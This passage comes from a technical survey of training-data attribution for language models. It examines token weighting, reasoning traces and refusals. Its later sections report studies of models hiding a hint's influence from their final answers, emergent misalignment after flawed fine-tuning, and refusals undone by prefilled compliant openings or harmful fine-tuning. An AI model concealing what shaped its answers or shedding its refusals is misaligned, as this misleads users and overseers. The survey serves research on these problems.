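| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Under log-odds, replacing the average with a sum recovers most of the lost recall. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 240, so averaging divides the fact document's total by a number 20 times larger. Much of the gain from top-ten selection here therefore comes from correcting the bias towards short documents described in the previous section. Without distractors, the documents have similar lengths, and log-odds alone raises the dot product from 0.07 to 0.99. EK-FAC with cross-entropy is the clearest case of dilution rather than length bias, because the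 top ten tokens do twice as well as the sum.

Top-ten averaging may have its own length bias, because a document of 240 tokens has many more chances than one of 12 to produce ten high scores by accident. In this benchmark, that would favour the correct documents over the distractors, but it cannot explain why the correct documents also outrank documents of similar length about other facts. Unlike influence, the top-ten score is also not additive, because different output tokens can select different training tokens.

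TRAK's final multiplication applies the $1-p$ factor to entire documents. In the fine-tuned models, this factor was about 0.008 for the correct documents, which the models had memorised, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors, so the distractors received more than 20 times as much weight. Applying the same multiplication to the averaged log-odds scores of other methods reduced recall with distractors to 0.02 or below for all of them.

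Rule Routings remained difficult. With both changes, EK-FAC reached an average recall of 0.55 and the dot product 0.31, while BM25 had 1.00.

### What retraining showed

Recall on CATT measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, which may differ from the documents that caused the answer. A distractor that ends in the right value and matches the query's format could make the answer more likely. Yu, Wang and colleagues therefore also ran a retraining test on an older benchmark, FTRACE-TREX.

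The researchers fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples and chose 50 facts it had learned. They used each attribution method to select up to 11,522 examples to remove, then retrained the model without them, using eight random seeds per removal set. They compared its accuracy on the 50 facts with that of control models retrained on all the data, which averaged 86%. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, at the largest removal budget.

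| Method | Published score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not applicable |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

This is better evidence for log-odds than the recall figures are, because the removed examples had a measurable effect on a newly trained model. The advantage held for every method at all three removal budgets, though it was only 4 or 5 points at the smallest budget of 2,000 examples. The choice of the top ten tokens mattered far less than on CATT. Under log-odds, it changed the result by between -6 and +4 points, depending on method and budget.

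Removing every example annotated as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing BM25's selection, which contained 76% of those examples, lowered it by 15. So on this benchmark, the examples that state a fact are mostly not the ones the answer depends on, and a method could have excellent recall of them and still miss the examples that affect the answer.

Removing the examples ranked highest by log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts about the same relations by 8 to 15 points, though it barely affected accuracy on facts about other relations. Yu, Wang and colleagues explain that some of the top-ranked examples teach a relation's general answer pattern.

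CATT covers only single-token answers and models fine-tuned on one task, so neither change has had an equally controlled test on a long response. In such a test, the analyst would also have to decide whether to use log-odds for the query tokens, a choice that does not matter in CATT's design. There is also no obvious way to choose how many tokens to keep when the right documents are unknown.

### Choosing tokens in the training data

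In instruction fine-tuning, the response-only loss already determines which training tokens count. Kim and colleagues average this loss over the answer tokens, so each token in a response of $T$ tokens has a weight of $(1-p_s)/T$. A token therefore has less weight when the model gives it a higher probability $p_s$ or when the response is longer.

Researchers can also score the tokens within each training document and then change how the model trains on the high-scoring ones. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) did this to make models less toxic. They first tried removing whole documents. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the documents by influence on a set of toxic completions, removed the top ones and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly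 the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 21%.

Documents often scored high because of common words and punctuation. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each document's influence on non-toxic completions and computed the difference separately for every training token. Tokens above the 99th percentile became candidates. They selected candidates first from documents with many high-scoring tokens, added the adjacent text, and stopped when they had selected 2% of the corpus. During training, they reversed the sign of the loss on the selected tokens, so the model learned to make them less likely.

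For the original Pythia-160M, 56% of prompts produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts. With the token-level method, the figure was 5.4%, compared with 30% after removing every document that a toxicity classifier had flagged. Perplexity rose only from 25.8 to 26.8. It rose more for Llama-3.2-1B, from 17.8 to 23.0, as the share of prompts with a toxic completion fell from 59% to 8.5%.

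These results show that the full procedure works, but not how much of its success comes from scoring tokens. Between the document experiment and the final method, the researchers also changed the query, the selection rule and the treatment of the selected text, and penalising a token is a stronger intervention than removing it. They report that taking only the highest-scoring tokens was ineffective in early trials, which suggests that the other steps matter. Their token scores use cross-entropy and so keep the $1-p$ factor, which makes toxic phrases that the model already predicts confidently less likely to reach the threshold.

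### Masking tokens that cause emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow, flawed data, such as bad medical advice, to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the tokens responsible for it, instead of the training examples that earlier attribution researchers looked for.

The experiment used an existing public version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on bad medical advice, along with 6,849 of the training examples, which contain 409,330 response tokens. A token's score is the amount by which the fine-tuning raised its log-probability. Computing it requires no gradients or query, only running the model with and without the fine-tuning. Only a further experiment can show whether the tokens that became more likely have anything to do with misalignment.

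For that experiment, Masud and Parvez fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the same text three times. One run used the full response loss, one gave zero weight to the 40% of response tokens with the highest scores, and one gave zero weight to a random 40%. Each model answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The researchers repeated the procedure with Qwen models.

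| Loss used in fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The difference is large in both families, but it is less clear what the masked tokens have in common. In Llama, the highest-scoring 1% of tokens contained few medical terms and an excess of words that make advice sound settled, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". Masud and Parvez suggest that misalignment may depend more on unwarranted certainty than on medical errors. But rare words also tend to score highly. After the researchers controlled for how surprising each token was to the original model, the excess remained in Llama and largely disappeared in Qwen.

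In the Llama data, a token's score had a correlation of 0.68 with its surprisal, the negative log-probability under the original model. Some of this correlation comes from the arithmetic. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so a token's score cannot exceed its surprisal. A token with an original probability of 0.99 can score at most 0.01, while one with an original probability of 0.01 can score up to 4.6. The same limit applies to any score based on changes in log-probability, including the one in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, when the log-probability rises.

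This also makes the random mask a weak control. It removes as many tokens as the targeted mask, but the model already predicts many of them well, so their gradients are small and barely affect training. The targeted mask removes the tokens the model would have learned most from. On held-out examples of the bad advice, perplexity was 12.5 after targeted masking and 6.3 after full training, so the model trained with the targeted mask had learned much less of the data, which may be partly why it stayed aligned.

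The perplexity results count somewhat against this explanation. Compared with random masking, targeted masking raised perplexity 3.7-fold on words of certainty but only 1.3-fold on medical terms, so the model still learned much of the medical vocabulary. Masud and Parvez acknowledge the problem and leave a random mask matched for surprisal to future work. They also ran each condition with only one seed. The experiment shows that the masked tokens were necessary for misalignment in these runs, but without the matched control it does not rule out that masking other, equally surprising tokens would also have prevented it.

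### When tokens with large gradients dominate

*Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) described the opposite failure earlier. In its experiments on GPT-2 and Qwen1.5, both now old, influence functions kept returning training samples that contained a few tokens with very large gradients. To test whether such tokens mattered, Liu and Yang retrained a model 100 times, leaving out one token each time. Some tokens with large gradients had little or no effect on the parameters.

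Their remedy, HAIF, rescales each training token's gradient to length 1 before summing them, then rescales the total. They tested it on invented people whose biographies gave a date of birth, an email address, a phone number and a home address. When the model correctly recalled one of these details, the method had to rank that person's biography first. For the largest GPT-2, EK-FAC succeeded in 9% of cases, and a method that rescales only whole-document gradients succeeded in 22%. Rescaling only the token gradients succeeded in 94%, and rescaling the total as well raised this to 96%. Rescaling a whole document's gradient doesn't change its direction, so it cannot help if one token has already determined that direction.

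On a harder dataset, where the biography gave a festival and the model had to supply its date, HAIF succeeded in 50% of cases, against 17% for the best alternative. That result means less because, when Liu and Yang retrained a model without individual biographies, the expected biography was the most influential for only 13% of correct answers, compared with 100% on the first dataset.

Liu and Yang also varied which query tokens they scored. On Chinese web text, where each query copied part of a training sequence, several methods were about equally accurate when the scored span began at the first token, but every method except HAIF became less accurate when it began at token 64. Liu and Yang found the largest gradients mainly among the initial tokens. A query that included those tokens shared their large gradients with the right training sequence, which made the two easy to match for reasons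 unrelated to the rest of the text.

Whether log-odds would make this problem worse depends on why a gradient is large. If it is large because the model gave the token a low probability, $1-p$ is close to 1, so switching to log-odds hardly changes that token's gradient but enlarges the gradients of tokens with higher probabilities. Log-odds then helps by reducing the low-probability token's share of the total.

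A gradient can also be large because small parameter changes strongly affect the token's logits. In the linear-layer gradient that Liu and colleagues write out, the $1-p$ factor shrinks only the gradients at the layer's outputs, so unusually large inputs can still produce a large term. Suppose a token with probability 0.999 has a log-odds gradient 100 times as long as that of a token with probability 0.5. Under cross-entropy, the more confident token's gradient is only one-fifth as long as the other's. The bound that Yu, Wang and colleagues proved applies to the logits, so it does not rule out such a difference in parameter gradients.

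A related risk of log-odds is that it restores weight to formatting tokens the model predicts with near certainty, such as punctuation, closing tags and end-of-text markers. Cross-entropy gives almost no weight to these tokens, even if the analyst forgets to mask them. An analyst who applies log-odds to a long response would therefore need to choose the mask more carefully than with cross-entropy. In the FTRACE-TREX experiment, Yu, Wang and colleagues excluded tokens of this kind from the loss, namely the markers before and after each answer, which occur in every example.

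Rescaling each token's gradient to length 1 would remove both sources of imbalance. A token's cross-entropy and log-odds gradients are parallel, so they become identical after rescaling. HAIF's first step therefore cancels $1-p$ exactly. Rescaling also discards real differences in how strongly each token affects the model, and it gives formatting tokens the same weight as all other tokens. Neither paper compares token-level rescaling with log-odds on the same data.

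## Tracing reasoning and final answers to training data

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, an analyst can look for the training data that influenced the reasoning, the answer that followed it, or the model's tendency to reach that answer regardless of the reasoning it writes. The influential data can differ among the three. Published studies have mostly scored the reasoning and the answer together, then drawn conclusions about how the model reaches its answers.

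### Three targets for one response

Let $r$ be the reasoning trace and $a$ the final answer. The log-probability of the response has two parts:

$$\log p_\theta(r, a \mid x) = \log p_\theta(r \mid x) + \log p_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

The first part is the score for the trace, the second is the answer-only score, and their sum is the whole-response score. None of these is the log-probability of the answer given only the question, which requires a sum over every trace the model might write:

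$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p_\theta(r \mid x)\, p_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Applying this rule to $\log p_\theta(a \mid x)$, and again to each product in the sum, gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p_\theta(r \mid x, a)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid x, r)\bigr]$$

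The weight $p_\theta(r \mid x, a)$ is the probability that the model wrote trace $r$, given that it ended with answer $a$. The bracketed term is the gradient of the whole-response score for that trace. A document's influence on the answer, regardless of the trace, is therefore a weighted average of its whole-response scores over the traces that lead to that answer.

An analyst can estimate this average by sampling responses according to the model's own probabilities, keeping those that end in 21, and averaging their whole-response scores. The kept responses are a fair sample of the traces that lead to 21, so their average score estimates the influence on the answer. Few samples end in a rare answer, so *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a model to generate traces that fit a given answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023)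 uses the same gradient to train models, but without the answer term, because in its setup the probability of an answer given a trace does not depend on the model's parameters.

The three targets can rank documents very differently. Suppose a model has three possible reasoning traces for (7 - 4) * 7. Two work it out correctly in different words, each with probability 0.3. The third ignores the brackets and reaches -21, with probability 0.4. The model answers 21 with probability 0.98 after either correct trace and never after the incorrect one. The analyst has a response that contains the first correct trace.

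| Effect of the document | Influence on the trace | On the answer, with this trace fixed | On the answer, whatever the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches the order of operations: moves 0.06 of probability from the wrong trace to the correct ones, half to each | 0.10 | 0 | **0.10** |
| Teaches the first wording: moves 0.03 from the second wording to the first | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Teaches restating results: raises 0.98 to 0.99 | 0 | **0.01** | 0.01 |

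Scoring the whole of this one response gives the first two documents 0.10 each, although only the first makes 21 more likely. If the analyst also scored a response with the second wording, the wording document would score about −0.10 there, and its average would be close to zero. The order-of-operations document would still score 0.10. One response is therefore an unbiased but noisy basis for explaining an answer, and much of the noise comes from how the model happened to phrase its working.

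Deleting the trace and scoring the answer straight after the question measures how likely the model is to give that answer without reasoning. This probability can be much lower than that of answering correctly after reasoning, so it is not the third target. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses separate symbols for the two probabilities.

### Why an answer-only score may measure copying

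In the table, only the document about restating results has any answer-only influence. The same is likely whenever the trace already states the answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model carries forward only the text from one token to the next. The model may store intermediate calculations to save time, but it could recompute them from the text. Its earlier work can therefore affect the final answer only through the tokens it wrote. If those tokens end in "3 * 7 = 21", the model does not need to multiply again.

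The factor $1-p$ makes the resulting scores tiny, but they can still be ranked, and normalising can make them look ordinary. For a single token with probability near 1, the information content $-\log p$ is almost equal to $1-p$. Dividing by it, as Ruis and colleagues do for whole completions, would cancel the factor and leave roughly the influence on the token's log-odds. The ranking would then look as substantial as any other, but would mostly reflect how the model learned to repeat itself.

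An answer-only score is more informative when the trace ends before reaching the answer, or when the model still has to choose a multiple-choice letter, round a number or decide what to tell the user. Even when the trace already contains the result, it is only a hypothesis that the model copies it into the answer. Levy and colleagues warn that a model may use its reasoning tokens in ways that do not match their meaning in English. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found suggestive signs that the first and last steps of a trace have a special influence, which is consistent with copying from the last step but does not establish it.

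### The case for procedural knowledge

Ruis and colleagues conducted the founding study of reasoning and pretraining data. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for each model. They gave each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. The scores covered the full completion, including the reasoning trace.

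The researchers then used Command R+, a model with about 100 billion parameters, to search for the answer to each question in its 500 highest-ranked documents, and checked the matches by hand. An answer to a reasoning question had to include every step, though the steps could be in separate documents. For the 7B model, the answer appeared for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of reasoning questions. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and zero. The 7.4% represents two questions, which would be 5% of 40, so the percentage seems to be based on fewer than 40 questions.

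The documents that ranked highly for reasoning questions often demonstrated a method. Code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model, and for all 20 with the 35B model. For the 7B model, a document's influence on one slope question correlated with its influence on another at 0.32 on average, compared with 0.06 for factual questions. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models reason by applying procedural knowledge from many documents rather than by retrieving the answers.

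The scores fairly directly support the first half of this conclusion, that documents showing a procedure make the reasoning trace more likely. The second half relies on answers not appearing in the top-ranked documents, which could be a result of the choice of scored tokens. A typical slope completion states the formula, lists the coordinates, substitutes them and repeats the result, so only a few of its tokens are results. A factual completion such as "The symbol for gold on the periodic table is 'Au'" is one sentence, and the answer is a larger part of it. A document that states the answer is therefore less likely to rank highly for a reasoning question than for a factual one, even if it has the same effect on the answer itself.

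Information content shows the imbalance more exactly. The information in a response is the information in its answer plus the information in its trace given that answer:

$$-\log p_\theta(r, a \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(a \mid x) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x, a)$$

Ruis and colleagues chose tasks that the models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the first term is only about 0.1 nats. The rest of the score depends on which of many possible traces the model wrote.

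### How well the conclusion survives

Two of the researchers' own checks count against this explanation. In the first, they searched for the intermediate steps. The whole-response score includes the tokens of these steps because they are part of the trace, and a model that retrieved its steps might be expected to draw on documents that state them. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that contained the answer to a step and were in the 5 million sampled, but not in the top 500. This rules out the simplest objection, that the sample did not contain the answers.

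In the detailed counts for the 7B model, 9 of the 43 documents found to contain the answer to a reasoning step ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of 73 for factual answers. For the 35B model, the counts were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17. Documents with step answers were therefore about half as likely to rank this highly as those with factual answers, a much smaller gap than the one between 7.4% and 55%. The counts seem to include documents from the earlier search of the top 500, so they are not an unbiased sample. A top-500 cut-off can also exclude documents that rank highly. One containing 4 + 5 = 9, a step in (5 + 4) * 2, ranked 2,140th, which is still in the top 0.05%.

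A document that contains the answer to a step may have ranked highly for another reason. The second-ranked document for (5 - 3) * 12 was a worksheet on the order of operations that included 5 - 3. It was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, which suggests that the worked method or its layout mattered more than that one subtraction.

The second check used control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. One prompt gave the slope of a line as -22, asked for the slope and told the model to think step by step. For the 7B model, document scores for this question had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for slope questions that required reasoning. A shared topic and similar prompts therefore cannot explain the correlation of 0.32.

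The controls do not rule out the wording of the trace as an explanation for the correlations, because the response to the -22 prompt does not set out the formula and the substitution. Ruis and colleagues found that layout mattered. Two completions from the 35B model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while two from the 7B model with the same answer and similar steps, but different line breaks, had a correlation of 0.55. For linear equations, only 34 of 190 question pairs had a correlation above the highest one with a control, and the researchers attributed most of the similarity to superficial features. The evidence for shared procedures was much stronger for slopes, where 138 of 190 pairs passed a similar test with the 35B model.

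Scoring the answers alone would help only if the analyst chose the right occurrence of each. Scoring the final 21 would not show whether the model retrieved 3 * 7 = 21. A better mask would score each result where the model first produces it: the 3 after "7 - 4 =" and the 21 after "3 * 7 =". If documents containing those calculations then ranked highest, the other tokens had been hiding evidence of retrieval. The case for procedural knowledge would be stronger if worked examples with different numbers still ranked highest. A fair comparison would also score only the name or number in answers to the factual questions.

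The extra computation would be modest. The researchers could hold about 80 query gradients in memory, enough for 40 questions with two masks each, and one pass through the documents would cover them all. A negative result would still be ambiguous because the method omits the attention layers, which Ruis and colleagues suggest may determine the actual numbers, and the fine-tuning data, which is a likely source of the models' step-by-step layout.

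### Fine-tuning data for mathematics and code

Later researchers asked which fine-tuning examples improve reasoning, and tested the results by training on different data. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) introduced Infra in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* Its target function is the average of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over 100 problems that the model answered correctly. They call $y$ the correct answer but do not specify whether it includes the reasoning trace.

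If $y$ includes the trace, problems with long traces dominate the average, because the formula sums over tokens without dividing by length. If $y$ is only the answer and follows the question directly, Infra measures how likely the model is to answer without reasoning. The choice of problems makes a considerable difference. Rankings from 50 problems correlated with those from 100 at 0.70 for mathematics and 0.60 for code. Kou and colleagues describe this as robust, but the choice of tokens could also affect the rankings.

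When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 17,000 long reasoning traces, hard mathematics problems had the most influence on mathematics, and easy programming problems had the most influence on code. Kou and colleagues therefore replaced the easy mathematics problems with hard ones and the hard programming problems with easy ones, then trained again. They also tried the opposite change.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
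|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |

AIME, a competition for secondary school students, has 30 problems a year, so the improvement from 10% to 20% means three more correct answers. The opposite change also raised the AIME scores. On a 14-billion-parameter model, both changes raised the 2025 AIME score from 13.3% to 23.3%. The code result on the smaller model is the clearest support for the influence scores, because the two changes moved accuracy in opposite directions. The experiment tests a rule about difficulty that the researchers drew from the scores, and they could have drawn the same rule using a different mask.

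The finer-grained results depend more on what $y$ contains. Kou and colleagues found that passages exploring another method after the right answer had a positive influence. If the scored responses contain such passages, training on similar ones would make those responses more likely even if it didn't improve correctness. Retraining supports a real benefit, though, because accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench after the researchers cut these passages from the training data. The cuts also shortened the training traces, which may account for part of the fall.

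The most influential tokens in the mathematical training traces included words such as "Wait" and "However" and openings such as "Okay, so I". The same doubt applies, since training on "Okay" makes a response that begins with "Okay" more likely. But an opening can also affect whether the model reasons well. In late-stage training data for the open model Olmo-3-7B, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes retraining the model after replacing "okay" with "chicken" in this data. "Chicken" then prompted the model to reason, while keeping its ordinary uses.

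An answer-only score would miss this cause, because it takes the opening as given. An average over many traces would include it.

In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) state their target more clearly. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small set of mathematical reasoning traces, and compared its answers to the 500 problems in MATH500 before and after. One group of queries contained problems the model got right only after fine-tuning, and the other contained problems it got right only before. For each query, they computed influence on the cross-entropy loss of the model's entire generated completion, so correctness affected which responses they scored but not which tokens.

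Humane and colleagues then removed training examples that contributed little to the correct completions, examples that pushed the model towards the incorrect ones, or examples that did both. Removing the examples that did both, 10% of the data, gave a score of 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing a random 10% gave 78.4%, and two other selection methods gave 80.2% and 80.5%. On AMC23, a harder competition, removing the examples that did both gave 11.6%, compared with 10.9% for random removal. But removing the 20% that contributed least to correct completions gave 7.2% on AMC23, worse than random removal. The selected data gave no consistent advantage when they used it to train a Qwen model.

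With one training run per setting, differences of two or three points are weak evidence. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint by its score on MATH500, the benchmark they used to compute influence.

Scoring all of an incorrect completion is particularly awkward because the reasoning may be sound for hundreds of tokens before one error. An example that teaches the sound steps would then seem to push the model towards the wrong answer. Scoring only the final answer would avoid this but would credit examples for teaching the model to repeat its mistaken result. Scoring the step that contains the error would be a better way to trace the mistake to training examples, if someone could locate that step. One could also sample several responses to each problem and average the whole-response scores of the correct ones, which would help separate the reasoning from its wording. Humane and colleagues'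 scores don't allow this because they always took the model's most likely next token, which gives only one response per problem.

### Evidence that traces and answers can have different causes

No published study appears to have ranked training data for the same responses with both a trace mask and an answer mask, so it is unknown how much the rankings would differ on ordinary reasoning problems. But research on disclosure shows that training can change one part of a response without changing the other.

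In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions along with a suggested answer from the user. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion but at most once in four attempts without it. They scored how well the model acknowledged influential suggestions without crediting the others, on a scale where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

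One version of Qwen3-8B was trained on examples whose reasoning included an added sentence saying that the suggestion was shaping the answer. It scored 0.74 for acknowledging the suggestion's influence in its reasoning but 0.50 in its final answer. Leaving the final statement about the suggestion out of the training loss made almost no difference, so the model had not simply learned to deny the influence in its final answer. Another version, trained on examples in which Zhou and colleagues had corrected only that final statement, scored 0.86 in its final answer. In 26% of its responses that contained a draft in the reasoning, the final statement contradicted that draft, up from 2% before training.

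Because the researchers chose the training data, this is causal evidence that the added sentences changed what the model disclosed in its trace but not in its answer. A ranking for the words of acknowledgement in the trace should therefore put the examples with those sentences near the top, while a ranking for the final statement should not. However, the result concerns an extra statement about the answer. When the answer is a number that the model has just derived in its trace, the trace and the answer have less room to differ.

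Such differences are common in models without this special training. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which they followed the hint. In 55.4% of these, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The reasoning-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also depended on the hint. When the hint was that a professor had suggested the answer, related words appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases.

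These figures probably overstate the gap, because Young searched for keywords, and some, such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", could easily occur by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. The large differences between models are harder to explain this way, since the keywords were the same for all models. In GPT-OSS-120B's 819 cases, a keyword appeared in the reasoning 93% of the time and never in the answer.

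Levy and colleagues note that some training methods reward only the final answer, so the reasoning trace can take any form that helps produce it. Young suggests that such rewards may teach models to leave hints out of the answer while still using them in the reasoning, but did not test this. To trace this omission to training data, an analyst would have to score the answer text, not the trace. An omission has no tokens to score, so the analyst would also need to compare the model's answer with a version that mentions the hint.

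## Refusals, trigger words and stated confidence

Some behaviours occupy only a few tokens of a response. A model may follow "I cannot" with 300 tokens of explanation, put one nonsense word into an ordinary paragraph, or state its confidence in an answer as 0.9. A whole-response score adds the influences on those few tokens to those on all the surrounding text. Scoring only the tokens that carry the behaviour avoids this, but the analyst has to know where they are. In some models, earlier text determines the outcome before those tokens appear.

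### Why opening words often settle a refusal

The best-known evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which studied chat models that are now old. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

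To test whether these words matter, Qi and colleagues forced base models, which have had no safety training, to begin their responses with a refusal phrase. Without a refusal phrase, the Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. With one, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Supplying the start of a harmful answer had the opposite effect. The Llama chat model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens, and in 57.0% when given 40.

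Qi and colleagues then measured how much safety training had changed the model at each position. They gave the base and chat versions the same harmful answers and compared their next-token predictions using the KL divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $y_{<k}$ is the text before position $k$. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

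The divergence shows where training changed the predictions, which may not be where the outcome is determined. Another experiment by Qi and colleagues links the two by showing that protecting the first five tokens prevented most of the increase in harmful responses after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, once with the usual loss and once with a loss that held the first five tokens close to the original model and constrained later tokens only weakly. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 88.9% with the usual loss, but only to 4.6% with the constrained loss.

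### How much weight the opening already has

The opening may already have a large weight in a whole-response gradient, depending on whether the response complies or refuses. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on harmful answers, the loss and the gradient were much larger at the first few tokens. The factor $1-p$ helps explain this, because a safety-trained model gives a compliant opening a low probability, but the rest of the answer is fairly predictable once that opening is in place.

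*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that later positions contribute little gradient in safety training if the base model already continues a long enough opening consistently. A probability near 1 directly shrinks a token's gradient at the logits. Bach and colleagues instead attribute the weaker gradients of later tokens to their dependence on more of the preceding text, but a long context does not by itself make a token's gradient small.

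When the response is a refusal that the model wrote itself, the opening can have very little weight. Suppose a refusal has 100 tokens, and the model gives the first five a probability of 0.99 and the other 95 a probability of 0.8. If all the log-odds gradients are equally long, the tokens have these weights:

| Target function | Weight of the five opening tokens | Weight of the other scored tokens | Opening's share |
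|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response, log-probability | 0.05 | 19 | 0.3% |
| First ten tokens, log-probability | 0.05 | 1 | 4.8% |
| First ten tokens, log-odds of each token | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Scoring only ten tokens excludes most of the explanation, but "I cannot" still gets less than a twentieth of the weight. To trace the refusal itself, an analyst would also have to switch to log-odds or narrow the mask to the refusal phrase.

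### From an opening phrase to the probability of refusing

Scoring one opening phrase is still different from scoring the decision to refuse, because a model can refuse in several ways, just as it can reach an answer through several reasoning traces. Suppose every opening in a set $R$ leads to a refusal and no other opening does. The probability of a refusal is then the total probability of the openings $o$ in $R$, and a suitable target function is

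$$f(\theta) = \log \sum_{o \in R} p_\theta(o \mid x)$$

For example, a model might begin with "I cannot" with probability 0.60 and "I apologize" with probability 0.36. A training document that shifts 0.06 of probability from "I apologize" to "I cannot" raises the log-probability of "I cannot" by about 0.10. The document would rank highly if the analyst scored only "I cannot", but its influence on $f$ is zero because the model would refuse exactly as often as before.

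The analyst can check the choice of $R$ by sampling responses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) represents refusal by a single first token, "I" for Llama-3.1-8B and either "I" or "As" for Qwen3-8B, which often begins a refusal with "As a language model". In sampled responses to WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge, these tokens began the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers. Llama's other responses most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%).

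Longer phrases also work well on newer models. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) collected refusal openings separately for seven open models, including three from the Gemma 4 family, and used them to detect refusals as each model wrote them. The phrases wrongly flagged at most 1.9% of the responses that a panel of three judge models had not counted as refusals.

### Scoring the first ten tokens

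He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used early-token scoring to study why fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a chat model less likely to refuse. They built two reference sets for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful set paired ten harmful instructions with compliant answers, and the safe set paired the same instructions with refusals. Some refusals were nearly identical, while others gave varied reasons for not answering.

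A training example's score was its gradient similarity to the harmful set minus its gradient similarity to the safe set. The loss covered only the first ten tokens of each response. He et al. called gradients from the first few tokens "more informative", reasoning that these tokens often show whether the model is declining or helping.

To test the ranking, they fine-tuned the model on either the 100 highest-ranked or the 100 lowest-ranked examples in a dataset, then gave it 520 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that received explicit help, averaged over five runs. After training on 100 random examples, the share was 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly, two instruction-tuning datasets.

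| Dataset and reference sets | Highest-ranked examples | Lowest-ranked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, harmful set only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
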